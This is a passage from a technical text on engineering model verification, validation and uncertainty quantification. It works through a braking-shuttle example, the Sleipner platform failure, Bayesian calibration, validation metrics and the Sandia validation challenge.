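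The wall belonged to a tricell, one of the small triangular spaces between the main cells of the base. These spaces filled with water, so their walls had to withstand its pressure. To calculate the forces, the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 *finite elements*, small blocks within which the program approximates the behaviour of the concrete. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the owner's inquiry as finding that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53 per cent of the correct values.

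NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) explains that the designers modelled the whole structure at once, which their computers could handle only with a coarse mesh. When NAFEMS analysed the joint with similarly distorted elements, the shear force was about 48 per cent wrong at the section where the program evaluated the stress, and about 62 per cent wrong if an engineer used the same value for the critical section at the end of the wall. The mesh alone can therefore explain an error as large as the one the inquiry found. Yet an engineer can calculate the shear force exactly by hand from the water pressure and the symmetry of the wall.

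A better mesh alone would not have saved the platform. The inquiry also found badly designed reinforcement, and concluded that the joint would have needed a separate analysis even if the calculated forces had been right. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, add that the design rules greatly overestimated the wall's strength. By those rules, the wall should have failed under 120 m of water, but it failed under about 65 m. The firm that designed the base had hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure, but their first computer run predicted failure at 62 m, close to the actual depth.

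The designers had used the software to identify the critical locations to check by hand. Because the software underestimated the load on this wall and overestimated its strength, it did not identify the ends of the wall as critical. The formal quality procedures did not catch the mistake either. The replacement had to be ready quickly, so engineers designed it with the hand methods of twenty years earlier instead of waiting for corrected software.

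### Surrogates with no order of accuracy

Engineers increasingly replace slow solvers with *learned surrogates*, machine-learning models trained on a solver's inputs and outputs. A surrogate that predicts the stopping distance directly has no time step to refine and therefore no order of accuracy, so Richardson extrapolation and the GCI do not apply. More training data may reduce its error, but the analyst has no theoretical rate to compare the improvement with.

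Comparing the surrogate with the solver on cases left out of the training measures only how well the surrogate reproduces the solver's output. A shuttle surrogate trained on runs with 0.2 s steps could learn to give 11 m and pass this test perfectly, with the solver's whole 1 m error still in its answer. The engineer therefore has to verify the solver first, and then add the surrogate's own error to the solver's. If the surrogate predicts the speed throughout the stop, the engineer can also substitute its output into the braking equation and calculate the residual. But as with an iterative solver, the engineer cannot tell from a small residual how many centimetres of error remain in the stopping distance.

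### Errors that cancel

Both errors in the Sleipner design made the wall look safer than it was. In the shuttle model, the coarse time step and the missing brake delay cancel each other out. An engineer who starts by comparing the runs in the table with the measured 11 m will therefore prefer the run with 0.2 s steps and no brake delay, which contains both errors.

Either improvement alone then makes the fit worse. Finer steps move the answer from 11 m towards 10 m, and adding the delay moves it to 13 m. The engineer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the finer steps were a waste of computing time and that the brakes have no delay. The engineer needs to make both changes to bring the model close to the measurement for the right reasons.

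ESRD's *Variational Crimes and Refloating the Costa Concordia* claims that users of older finite-element programs do something similar, choosing elements so that approximation errors offset conceptual errors in the model. ESRD sells a competing product, but the claim is easy to test on a particular model by refining the mesh and checking whether the agreement holds.

Oberkampf and Trucano point out that if the engineer verifies the model first, good or bad agreement with the experiment cannot influence how the engineer judges numerical accuracy. For the shuttle, that means refining the original model until the answer settles at 10 m. If the track test then gives 11 m, the time step cannot explain the 1 m difference, and the engineer has a reason to look at the brakes.

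## Separating the kinds of uncertainty

Once the time steps are small enough, numerical error no longer matters to the shuttle's operator. The engineer still does not know exactly how hard the brakes grip, how much one stop will differ from the next, or whether the braking equation leaves something out. More testing will reduce only some of this uncertainty.

### Scatter, ignorance and missing physics

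Suppose the operator has to decide about the route with 11.5 m of clear road before anyone has tested the shuttle on a track. In records from similar vehicles, stopping distances from 10 m/s have a standard deviation of 0.25 m, because the tyres, the road surface and the passengers vary. This is *aleatory uncertainty*, variation from case to case that more knowledge would not remove, even after a thousand measured stops.

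The brake supplier promises only that the deceleration will average between 4.6 and 5.0 m/s². By the braking equation, v²/2a, the mean stopping distance is then between 10.0 and 10.87 m. The shuttle has one particular mean, but the engineer doesn't know it. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced by evidence. Twenty-five test stops would be enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.1 m.

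*Model-form uncertainty* is epistemic uncertainty about whether the equations themselves are right. If the brakes engage 0.1 s late, the shuttle travels an extra metre and its mean stopping distance lies between 11.0 and 11.87 m, outside the range the engineer calculated. The error would stay hidden even if the supplier specified the deceleration more tightly.

### How mixing them changes the decision

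If the scatter follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that a stop exceeds 11.5 m depends heavily on the unknown mean. With a mean of 10.0 m, the limit is six standard deviations away and the chance is about one in a billion. With a mean of 10.87 m, it is 0.6 per cent. An engineer who treats every mean in the range as equally likely and averages the resulting chances gets a single figure of 0.05 per cent.

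Suppose the operator will accept one overrun in a thousand stops, or 0.1 per cent. The averaged figure is well below this limit. An engineer who keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart would report that the chance of an overrun is between almost zero and 0.6 per cent. The shuttle might therefore overrun six times as often as the operator allows, and a day of track tests would probably show whether it exceeds the limit.

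The averaged figure is also easy to misread as a frequency. The mean doesn't change at random from one stop to the next, so at a hundred stops a day, a shuttle with a mean of 10.87 m would overrun about four times a week, and one with a mean of 10.0 m practically never would. Neither rate matches the overrun every two or three weeks that 0.05 per cent suggests.

According to *Including Epistemic Uncertainty in Engineering Decision Making*, the most common practice in design is to count only aleatory uncertainty, such as the year-to-year variation in floods, and leave out epistemic uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, show how much this can hide. They calculated the chance that the soil under a 10 m wide foundation, designed with a safety factor of two, would fail to carry its design load. Counting only natural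 variation, they got 3.9 per cent. When they allowed for not knowing some of the parameters of that variation exactly, such as the soil's average weight and cohesion, they got a range from 0.28 to 22 per cent.

### Nested sampling and probability boxes

Engineers usually represent aleatory uncertainty with a probability distribution. If they know only the limits of an epistemic quantity, they can represent it with an interval, without assuming that some values inside it are more likely than others. The simplest way to carry an interval through a model is to calculate the result at both ends, as with the two decelerations above. This works if the result only rises or only falls across the interval. Otherwise, engineers have to search the interval for the largest and smallest results.

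*Nested sampling* handles both kinds together. In an outer loop, the program picks a value for each epistemic quantity. In an inner loop, it holds those values fixed and draws many random cases. For the shuttle, the outer loop might step through 100 means from 10.0 to 10.87 m, while the inner loop simulates 10,000 stops for each mean and finds the fraction longer than 11.5 m. The engineer reports the lowest and highest of the 100 resulting probabilities, without averaging them.

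That is a million stops, which a computer can simulate almost instantly with the braking formula. If each run took an hour, the same scheme would take 114 years. Engineers with slow models have to use a faster substitute for the model or a sampling scheme that needs fewer runs, such as the one based on ranked results that reactor analysts use.

The outer loop produces a family of cumulative distributions, each a curve that gives the fraction of stops no longer than each distance. The upper and lower bounds of that family form a *probability box*, or p-box. For the shuttle, between 7 and 98 per cent of stops will end within 10.5 m, and between 99.4 and almost 100 per cent will end within 11.5 m.

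This p-box is *parametric* because the engineer has assumed a normal distribution and left only its mean uncertain. A *distribution-free* p-box allows any cumulative curve between the two bounds, including some that, as Li and colleagues point out, make little physical sense. The assumed shape matters most for rare events. If the engineer knew the standard deviation and the range of the mean but not the shape, a general inequality would show only that the chance of an overrun is below 14 per cent.

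The upper bound of 0.6 per cent means that the shuttle will overrun in no more than six stops in a thousand, wherever the mean lies within its range, provided that the scatter is normal and the equation is right. A p-box covers only the uncertainties included in it. If the brakes engage 0.1 s late, for example, the range for the probability of overrunning becomes 2 to 93 per cent.

### Putting a probability on everything

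Bayesians use probability for degrees of belief as well as for frequencies, so they can put a distribution on the unknown mean. They start with a *prior*, which expresses their beliefs before seeing the data, and update it as measurements arrive. According to *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, Bayesians claim that a single probability distribution can model any uncertainty, whatever its origin. The shuttle's 0.05 per cent is a Bayesian answer with the flat weighting of the means as its prior.

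They can treat model form in the same way. If the engineer puts the chance that the brakes engage 0.1 s late at one in ten, the overall chance of an overrun rises from 0.05 per cent to about 4.4 per cent. Nearly all the risk then comes from the possible delay. A p-box analysis that included the delay would give an upper bound of 93 per cent, which is correct but makes no use of the engineer's belief that a delay is unlikely.

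The strongest argument for the Bayesian approach is that it helps people make decisions. An operator comparing the cost of overruns with the cost of a slower timetable needs an expected number of overruns, which an interval does not supply. Bayesian methods also have a standard procedure for updating estimates with new data, which Li and colleagues say interval methods lack. They add that designing only for the upper bound can be wastefully cautious.

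The main argument against it is that the prior can decide the outcome. An engineer who suspects worn brakes might spread the probability over only the upper third of the range, from 10.58 to 10.87 m. The chance of an overrun then becomes 0.16 per cent, which exceeds the operator's limit, although neither engineer has measured anything. A flat prior also implies an even chance that the mean is below 10.435 m, which nobody has evidence for. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, a discussion among risk analysts, describes an emerging view in engineering that, for this reason, ignorance may need a different method from variability, but not all the participants agree.

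Li and colleagues applied both approaches to a structure that fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. The strength averaged 50 and the load 20.

| Treatment of the means and standard deviations | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.27% |
| Known within intervals, normal distributions | 0.005% to 2.8% |
| Distribution-free p-box | 0.004% to 3.0% |
| Bayesian priors | Average 2.2%, 95% interval from almost 0 to 16% |

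The Bayesian result looks the most pessimistic, but the priors were much wider than the intervals. For the mean strength, the interval ran from 45 to 55, while the prior had a standard deviation of 10. The table therefore does not show whether the Bayesian or the interval approach is more cautious when both start from the same information.

The researchers then updated the priors with five measurements each of strength and load. They report that the uncertainty fell by 63 per cent and that the intervals narrowed. The spread did fall relative to the average, but the 95 per cent interval widened in percentage points and now ran from 0.37 to 24 per cent. The measured loads had averaged 31 instead of 20, so the better-informed estimate of the risk to the structure was higher than the estimate from the priors alone.

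The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that separating the two kinds of uncertainty may lead people to misinterpret the bounds on a probability. For example, an operator might mistake the shuttle's 0.6 per cent for a 95 per cent confidence limit, when it comes from assuming the worst mean in the range.

An operator can use the expected rate of 0.05 per cent to estimate costs, and the upper bound of 0.6 per cent to see how bad things could be if the brakes are at the weak end of their specification. Analysts of earthquake hazards already report more than an average. The National Academies Press's *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes a method that keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout and displays the epistemic part in full to users of the results. Li and colleagues recommend trying several methods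 on critical decisions and gathering more information if the methods lead to different choices.

### A term for what the model leaves out

Giving a probability to late brakes requires somebody to have thought of late brakes. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way of allowing for model errors that nobody has identified:

measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

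Here x stands for the conditions, such as the shuttle's speed, and θ for the parameters, such as its deceleration. The model discrepancy, δ, can vary with x, and ε is random noise. The analyst learns about θ and δ together from the data.

To do so, the analyst needs a prior for an unknown curve. Kennedy and O'Hagan used a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby conditions usually have similar discrepancies. Its mean is zero, so before seeing any data the analyst considers the model equally likely to predict too much or too little. In his lecture slides, *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), O'Hagan justifies the extra term on the grounds that it accounts for an uncertainty analysts would otherwise ignore and helps prevent them from over-fitting θ.

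Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, used an imaginary "simple machine" to demonstrate the danger of leaving out the discrepancy term. The model makes the machine's output proportional to the effort put in, so its only parameter is the slope β. The real machine departs from that straight line. When the analyst fits the line anyway, without a discrepancy term, the estimate of β is biased and its error band is far too narrow.

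The shuttle with late brakes shows why this happens. Its stopping distance averages 3 m from 5 m/s and 11 m from 10 m/s. An engineer makes 25 stops at each speed, with a scatter of 0.25 m, and fits an equation that leaves out the brake delay. The best-fitting deceleration is 4.52 m/s², with a 95 per cent margin of about 0.04 m/s². The true value is 5 m/s², about twelve times that margin above the estimate. More stops would shrink the margin but leave the estimate near 4.52 m/s², because the usual formula for the margin accounts for scatter but not for errors in the equation.

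Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that adding a discrepancy term corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but that they recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors on the discrepancy. For example, at 10 m/s, a deceleration of 5 m/s² with a discrepancy of 1 m fits the data as well as 4.55 m/s² with no discrepancy, so no number of stops at that speed can distinguish them.

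An engineer who knows something about brakes can do better. A delay of t seconds adds a distance of t times the speed, so the two average stops give two equations:

25/2a + 5t = 3

100/2a + 10t = 11

The solution is a = 5 m/s² and t = 0.1 s. The engineer gets the right answer by knowing the form of the error, which the flexible Gaussian process does not specify.

*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the method in general. It cites earlier examples of unreasonable parameter estimates but finds that predictions of the real system are more robust. An operator who only wants to know the stopping distance at speeds already tested can therefore tolerate a wrong estimate of the deceleration. But the estimate must be right for a brake supplier checking whether the brakes meet their specification, and for anyone predicting stopping distances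 at untested speeds, where no data constrain the discrepancy.

### Who decides which kind it is

Part of the 0.25 m scatter, which was supposed to be irreducible, comes from the passengers' weight, which the operator could measure. Suppose the varying load accounts for a standard deviation of 0.15 m and everything else for 0.20 m, which combine to give 0.25 m. If the mean is 10.87 m, a shuttle with an average load has a 0.08 per cent chance of overrunning. With a load heavy enough to add 0.3 m, the chance is 5 per cent. The operator can therefore reduce the risk by limiting the number of passengers, which was not apparent from the overall figure of 0.6 per cent.

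Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Chabridon (2020) concludes from their paper that the classification depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature. He still finds it useful because it identifies the uncertainties that people could reduce soon and makes an analysis more transparent to decision-makers.

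If the sorting is a choice, analysts can reach different conclusions from the same inputs. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) set out to test whether classifying the inputs to a model of weld failure in nuclear plants differently would change the lessons for decision-makers. It used nested sampling, with aleatory inputs in the inner loop and epistemic inputs in the outer one. PNNL mentions a view that an unclear classification is unimportant if those lessons stay the same. For the shuttle, the lessons would change. An engineer who classed the uncertain mean as aleatory would average over it, report 0.05 per cent and approve the route, while one who classed it as epistemic would report up to 0.6 per cent and ask for track tests. Analysts should therefore state their classification and try another wherever the choice is debatable.

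Machine-learning researchers adopted the same two terms, usually spelling the first "aleatoric", but have used them less consistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found that in a popular account, each word refers to several different mathematical quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, or the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited training. These can all differ. For example, a model that makes wrong assumptions may remain unsure about something that isn't random, even after unlimited training.

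*Position* (2025) gives a case in which two definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Only two explanations remain, and each predicts a different outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it means how many explanations remain, because the data have ruled out all but two.

The standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, can also conflict with the standard way of measuring it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines a system with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where every result is a fair coin flip. In the second, a hidden fact determines the result. No amount of data from the first region helps to predict a result in the second, but a single observation in the second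 would settle it. The standard measure, which calculates how much knowing the hidden fact would reduce uncertainty about the result, counts all the uncertainty in the second region as epistemic, while the standard definition doesn't, because more data from the first region would never remove it.

Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that needs data from a different source to remove it. Developers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. In Young's experiments, this disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

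Bickford Smith and colleagues would start from the decision instead. They measure uncertainty as the loss expected after choosing the best available action, then ask how much new data would reduce that loss. The shuttle's operator would therefore ask which test is most likely to prevent a serious mistake, however the uncertainty is classified.

The two-region example is an extreme case, as Young acknowledges. If even a small share of the data comes from the second region, the uncertainty eventually falls, but the smaller that share, the more observations are needed. Suppose the operator later wanted to run the shuttle in the rain, and only one in 10,000 recorded stops was on a wet road. The operator would learn almost nothing about wet braking from the first thousand records, and could learn more from an afternoon of braking tests on a wetted track.

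## Measuring agreement with experiments

The shuttle's operator can measure its stopping distance simply by stopping it, but assessing the braking model takes more work. The test crew has to record the conditions of each stop as well as the distance, and the engineer has to choose a *validation metric*, a number that measures how much predictions differ from measurements. Different metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same model and data.

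### What a validation experiment has to record

Engineers run most experiments to learn about a design or a physical process, but a validation experiment tests a model. The crew must therefore measure every input the modeller has to enter. For the shuttle, these inputs include the initial conditions, such as its speed at the brake command, and the boundary conditions, such as the slope and grip of the road.

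The crew should report the conditions that occurred, even if the test plan called for different ones. Oberkampf and Trucano trace this rule in reactor safety to a committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, which in 1977 began recommending how to design standard experiments on loss-of-coolant accidents. The committee also wanted careful estimates of measurement uncertainty and an analysis of which factors affect the results most. Suppose the plan calls for 10 m/s but the shuttle is moving at 10.2 m/s. The braking equation gives 10.4 m for that speed. An engineer who entered the planned speed would attribute the extra 0.4 m to an error in the equation instead of to the higher speed.

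Repeated stops reveal random measurement error, because it changes from one stop to the next, but they do not reveal systematic error. A measuring wheel that reads 1 per cent long adds about 0.1 m to every stop, and the crew will notice only if it checks the wheel against another instrument.

The engineer should receive the measured inputs first, and the measured distances only after filing the prediction. Otherwise the engineer can adjust the model to fit, knowingly or not. Measuring more than the quantity of interest also helps. For example, a record of the speed during each stop would show whether the extra distance came from brakes that engaged late or brakes that were weak.

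All this requires modellers and experimenters to plan the test together. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, the two groups have often been competitors and even adversaries in American fluid dynamics.

### Testing whether the error is zero

In the earlier examples, the shuttle stopped in 11 m. Suppose a mechanic then adjusts the brakes to engage sooner. A test rig measures the braking deceleration as 5 m/s², with a standard uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.125 m/s². The braking equation still predicts 10 m. The crew makes ten stops from 10 m/s and measures 10.2, 10.6, 10.1, 10.9, 10.4, 10.7, 10.3, 10.8, 10.5 and 10.5 m. The mean is 10.5 m and the standard deviation is 0.26 m.

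Engineers have traditionally plotted predictions and measurements on one graph and judged the fit by eye. *Measures of agreement between computation and experiment* (Oberkampf and Barone, 2006) describes such graphs as valuable but essentially qualitative. If the axis ran from 0 to 100 m, all ten stops would appear to lie on the prediction.

A *hypothesis test* starts by assuming that the model is right and calculates how surprising the data would then be. For the mean of n measurements with standard deviation s, the usual statistic is:

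t = (measured mean − prediction) / (s/√n)

For the shuttle, this is 0.5/0.082, or 6.1. If the true mean were 10 m, a result this far from zero would occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten stops, so the engineer rejects the model. Banks use similar tests in backtesting, where they compare a risk model's forecasts with later losses.

The outcome of the test depends heavily on the amount of data. The first three stops average 10.3 m and give a t of 2.0, but the usual 5 per cent test requires 4.3 for a sample that small, so an engineer with only those stops would not have rejected the model. With ten thousand stops, the test would almost certainly reject a model that was wrong by 1 cm, an error too small for any operator to care about.

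A *Bayes factor* compares the model with an alternative:

B = probability of the data if the model is right / probability of the data if the alternative is right

*Validation of the thermal challenge problem using Bayesian Belief Networks* (2005), a report from Sandia, uses this ratio as a validation metric. Unlike a hypothesis test, the ratio can provide evidence for a model. But the engineer has to specify the alternative, and "the model is wrong" is not specific enough, because the calculation depends on how wrong the model might be.

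Suppose the engineer takes the scatter of single stops as 0.25 m and describes the alternative as an unknown error centred on zero. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the first three stops favour the alternative by about two to one. If the standard deviation is 5 m, the same stops favour the model by four to one, because the alternative now spreads its probability over errors of several metres that the crew did not observe. After all ten stops, the data favour either alternative over the model by more than a million to one. The choice of standard deviation matters most when data are scarce, as they usually are in expensive experiments.

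### An interval for the model's error

Oberkampf and Barone's metric estimates the size of the error and gives a confidence interval for it:

error = (prediction − measured mean) ± t* × s/√n

Here t* is the value from statistical tables for the chosen confidence and the number of measurements. For ten stops and 95 per cent confidence, t* is 2.26, so the half-width is 0.18 m. The model is short by 0.5 m, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.68 m.

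The operator learns much more from this interval than from the rejection. The error is not zero, but it may be more or less than the half-metre that the use statement allows. Three stops would have given an interval from 0.36 m too long to 0.96 m too short, which is clearly too wide to be evidence of a good model.

For experiments that cover a range of conditions, such as several speeds, Oberkampf and Barone give one version of the metric that interpolates between closely spaced measurements and another that fits a regression curve through sparse ones. The metric compares only means, so an engineer could not use it to check a prediction of how often the shuttle will make an unusually long stop. It also leaves out uncertainty in the model's inputs, and a systematic measurement error shifts the whole interval without widening it.

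### The area between two distributions

Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008), in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, compare whole distributions. Let F(x) be the predicted fraction of stops no longer than x, and Sₙ(x) the measured fraction. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

The braking equation predicts a single distance, 10 m, so F jumps from 0 to 1 there. All ten measured stops are longer, so the area is the average amount by which they exceed the prediction, 0.5 m.

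The engineer has no settings to choose, so anyone with the same data gets the same area, in metres. The area also reflects differences in spread. If the equation predicted exactly 10.5 m for every stop, the error in the mean would be zero, but the area would still be 0.2 m because real stops vary.

With few measurements, the area is rarely close to zero, even for a perfect model. If real stops followed the predicted distribution exactly, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, ten stops would still give an average area of about 0.1 m, and a single stop would give an average of 0.28 m. The engineer has to allow for this sampling error separately.

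The metric also ignores the order of the data. Ferson and colleagues imagine a weather model that is half a year out of phase, so it predicts summer temperatures in winter. Over a whole year its distribution of temperatures could match the real one exactly, and the area would be zero. Robotics researchers use correlation to compare success in simulation with success on real robots. Correlation would reveal this fault but not a constant error like the shuttle model's half metre.

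To combine tests from different conditions, the engineer can replace each measurement with the fraction of its predicted distribution that lies below it. If the predictions are good, these fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. This lets the engineer pool stops from 5 and 10 m/s, or even pool stopping distances with brake temperatures, but the pooled result is no longer in metres.

Ferson and colleagues think the area's physical units make it easy for engineers to interpret. But Maupin, Swiler and Porter (2019), in *Validation Metrics for Deterministic and Probabilistic Data*, find metrics for probabilistic data in general harder to interpret than simpler ones. An area of 0.2 m, for example, could come from a wrong mean or a wrong spread, and the operator would need to know which.

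### Allowing for uncertain inputs

ASME's V&V 20 standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer starts from the *comparison error*, the simulated result S minus the measured result D. It then estimates how much of that error could come from something other than the model's equations. Three standard uncertainties combine into the *validation uncertainty*:

E = S − D

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

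For the shuttle, E is 10 − 10.5, or −0.5 m. The numerical uncertainty, u_num, is 0.02 m with fine time steps. The input uncertainty, u_input, is about 0.25 m, because an error of 0.125 m/s² in the deceleration changes the predicted distance by that much. The data uncertainty, u_D, is 0.08 m, the standard error of the mean of ten stops. Together they give a validation uncertainty of 0.26 m.

The error due to the equations then lies within about E ± 2u_val, or between −1.03 and +0.03 m. This range just includes zero, so a wrong value for the deceleration could account for the whole half-metre difference.

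| Method | Result for the ten stops | What the engineer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis test | t = 6.1 | The prediction of 10 m is wrong |
| Confidence interval | Short by 0.32 to 0.68 m | The error may be above or below 0.5 m |
| Area metric | 0.5 m | The mismatch is at the limit of the tolerance |
| V&V 20 | Error between −1.03 and +0.03 m | The equation itself may be right |

These conclusions are compatible because the methods assess different things. The first three measure how well the prediction of 10 m matches the result on the track, while V&V 20 assesses the equation that produced the prediction, allowing for uncertainty in an input. An operator who will use the 10 m figure needs the confidence interval, because an error in that figure affects passengers' safety whether it comes from the equation or the deceleration. An engineer deciding whether to rewrite the equation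 or measure the brakes again needs the V&V 20 result.

### Why vaguer inputs make a model easier to pass

Suppose the engineer pays for a better test of the brakes that again gives 5 m/s² but halves the uncertainty in the deceleration. The V&V 20 range narrows to between −0.80 and −0.20 m. It now excludes zero, so the equation that had seemed possibly right is shown to be wrong. If the test had instead doubled the original uncertainty, the range would have been −1.51 to +0.51 m and the equation would have passed easily. An analyst who wants a model to pass therefore has a reason not to measure its inputs too precisely.

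The area metric behaves similarly when the prediction is an interval. Ferson and colleagues measure the shortest distance between prediction and data, so an observation inside the predicted interval adds nothing to the area. If the engineer allows the deceleration to lie anywhere from 4.75 to 5.25 m/s², the equation predicts a stopping distance between 9.52 and 10.53 m. Six of the ten stops fall inside that interval, and the area drops from 0.5 to 0.09 m. If the deceleration can range from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s², all ten fall inside and the area is zero. Likewise, for probability boxes, only the parts of the prediction and data that don't overlap count.

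Ferson and colleagues defend this rule. A modeller who forecasts a temperature between 20 and 40 °C claims less than one who forecasts exactly 30 °C, and they think the modeller should get credit for admitting doubt. Otherwise, they say, there would be no point in analysing the uncertainty. They also treat accuracy and precision as separate virtues, and think a useful model needs both. They considered a stricter rule under which prediction and data agree perfectly only if both are equally vague, but rejected it because a precise theory would then score worse when the measurements were poor.

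Their argument is sound as long as the width of the prediction is reported next to the area. A safety decision may also need the worst case. In one of their examples, the smallest possible area between a vague prediction and vague data is 0.07 and the largest is 3.0, so the model could be almost perfect or much worse on the same evidence.

### Failing to reject a model is not validating it

The hypothesis test did not reject the braking model after three stops, and the V&V 20 range for the model's error still included zero after ten. Neither result validates the model, because in both cases the evidence was too weak to distinguish a good model from a bad one. The V&V 20 range also includes an error of 1 m, twice what the operator can tolerate.

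The remedy is to assume that the model and the measurement differ by more than the tolerance until the data show otherwise. In simple cases, according to the National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction*, an engineer can test whether they do. The engineer should accept the model only if the whole interval for the difference lies within half a metre of zero. Poor data and vague inputs then make the model harder to accept, because they widen the interval.

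By this rule the shuttle model fails on both ranges, because the confidence interval reaches 0.68 m and the V&V 20 range reaches 1.03 m. The half-width of the V&V 20 range, 0.53 m, exceeds the tolerance, so the model would have failed on that range even if the ten stops had averaged exactly 10 m. A five-minute calculation before the test would have shown the engineer this, and that the brakes needed a better measurement first.

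The engineer might reasonably ask for a looser tolerance now that the adjusted brakes leave more room, as long as the new tolerance does not depend on the model's error. The engineer could also reasonably calibrate the equation by adding a 0.05 s delay, which would bring the prediction to 10.5 m, and then test the calibrated equation on new stops.

In *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool*, Vanslette, Tohme and Youcef-Toumi (2019) propose a "Bayesian Validation Metric", the probability that the model and the data meet the analyst's explicit definition of agreement. They show that the standard metrics, including hypothesis tests, Bayes factors and the area metric, are special cases. If agreement means an error in the mean of less than 0.5 m, and the engineer starts with no opinion about the error, the ten stops give the shuttle model a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. For a limit of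 0.7 m, the chance is 98 per cent. The unification is useful mainly because it shows which definition of agreement each metric uses, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

### The Sandia thermal challenge

The shuttle example involves one engineer and several metrics. In May 2006, Sandia gave several teams the same model, data and decision, which was closer to real practice. *Overview of Sandia Validation Challenge Workshop* (Field, 2008) reports that the organisers picked participants with opposing views, including Bayesians, their critics, and people who regarded validation as a form of calibration. The three problems concerned heat, vibration and a loaded frame.

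Dowding, Pilch and Hills, in *Formulation of the thermal problem*, set out the heat problem. The model calculates how heat spreads through a slab that is heated on one side. A device made of this material meets the regulatory requirement if its surface has less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 900 °C after 1,000 seconds. The teams had three sets of data, none of them from the regulatory conditions themselves:

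| Data | Slab thickness | Heating, W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization: conductivity and heat capacity of samples | – | – |
| Ensemble: temperatures in four configurations | 1.27 or 2.54 cm | 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Accreditation: temperatures in one configuration | 1.9 cm | 3,000 |
| Regulatory conditions: no data | 1.9 cm | 3,500 |

The organisers generated the "measurements" with a more elaborate hidden model that stood in for nature. They added no measurement error, and the slab model was simple enough that the teams could ignore numerical error. The exercise therefore tested only how people handle varying materials and a flawed model.

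Liu, Bayarri and colleagues (2006) wrote one of the seven papers on the problem, *A Bayesian Analysis of the Thermal Challenge Problem*. They first drew many values of conductivity and heat capacity from distributions fitted to the sample data, ran the model with them, and counted how often the surface exceeded 900 °C. It did so in 8 per cent of runs with a medium-sized data set and 6 per cent with a larger one. They call this method naive and generally wrong because it predicts the model's temperature without accounting for the model's error.

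Liu and colleagues then added a bias term, following Kennedy and O'Hagan, and estimated it from the heating tests. In the four ensemble configurations, the bias seemed negligible. When they included the hotter accreditation test, its standard deviation rose from about 22 to about 150 °C in the larger data set. A team with only the ensemble data would have thought the model nearly perfect. They suspect the cause is the model's assumption that conductivity is constant, since conductivity changes with temperature in the sample data.

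With the bias included, the chance of exceeding 900 °C was 2 per cent with the medium data set and 4 per cent with the larger one. The typical device reached only about 700 °C, but the material varied so much between specimens that too many devices would overheat.

Other teams used quite different methods. Hills and Dowding, in *Multivariate approach to the thermal challenge problem*, used a metric that allows for correlation between the errors at different measurements. If a slab is 20 °C too hot at one moment, it will probably still be too hot a little later, so a hundred readings from one test provide much less evidence than a hundred independent readings would. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg also submitted a solution, and another team combined significance tests with calibration.

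Hills, Dowding and Swiler report in *Thermal challenge problem* that every approach predicted the device would fail the requirement, but that the estimated probabilities varied by an order of magnitude. The teams had described the material differently, chosen different metrics, and disagreed about whether to use the heating tests to improve the model or only to judge it.

The verdict was unanimous partly because the limit was strict. If the regulator had allowed a 5 per cent chance, the device would have passed on Liu and colleagues' final estimates but failed on their naive ones. The participants also cannot find out who was closest, because the organisers decided never to reveal the hidden model.

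Sandia held another challenge in 2014, with a different problem. Hu, in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, again reports seven responses and significant differences in the predicted probability of failure. A decision-maker given a failure probability by one team should therefore ask how much it would change if another team, or the same team using another method, analysed the same data.

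## Predicting outside the tested conditions

Suppose the operator now wants to run the shuttle at 20 m/s on a faster road, where an obstacle could be 45 m away when the brake command comes. The braking equation gives a stopping distance of 40 m, but the test track is too short for the shuttle to reach 20 m/s.

The *tested range* is the set of conditions in which somebody has compared a model with measurements. For the shuttle with its adjusted brakes, it is ten stops from 10 m/s on a dry road. The *range of use* is the set of conditions in which people will rely on the model. Oberkampf and colleagues think that in most engineering design the tested range covers the whole range of use. It covers only part of that range when engineers predict how a new car body will crumple or how a probe will enter another planet's atmosphere. For many systems whose failure would be catastrophic, the two ranges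 do not overlap, because nobody can run experiments in closely related conditions.

### Three explanations for half a metre

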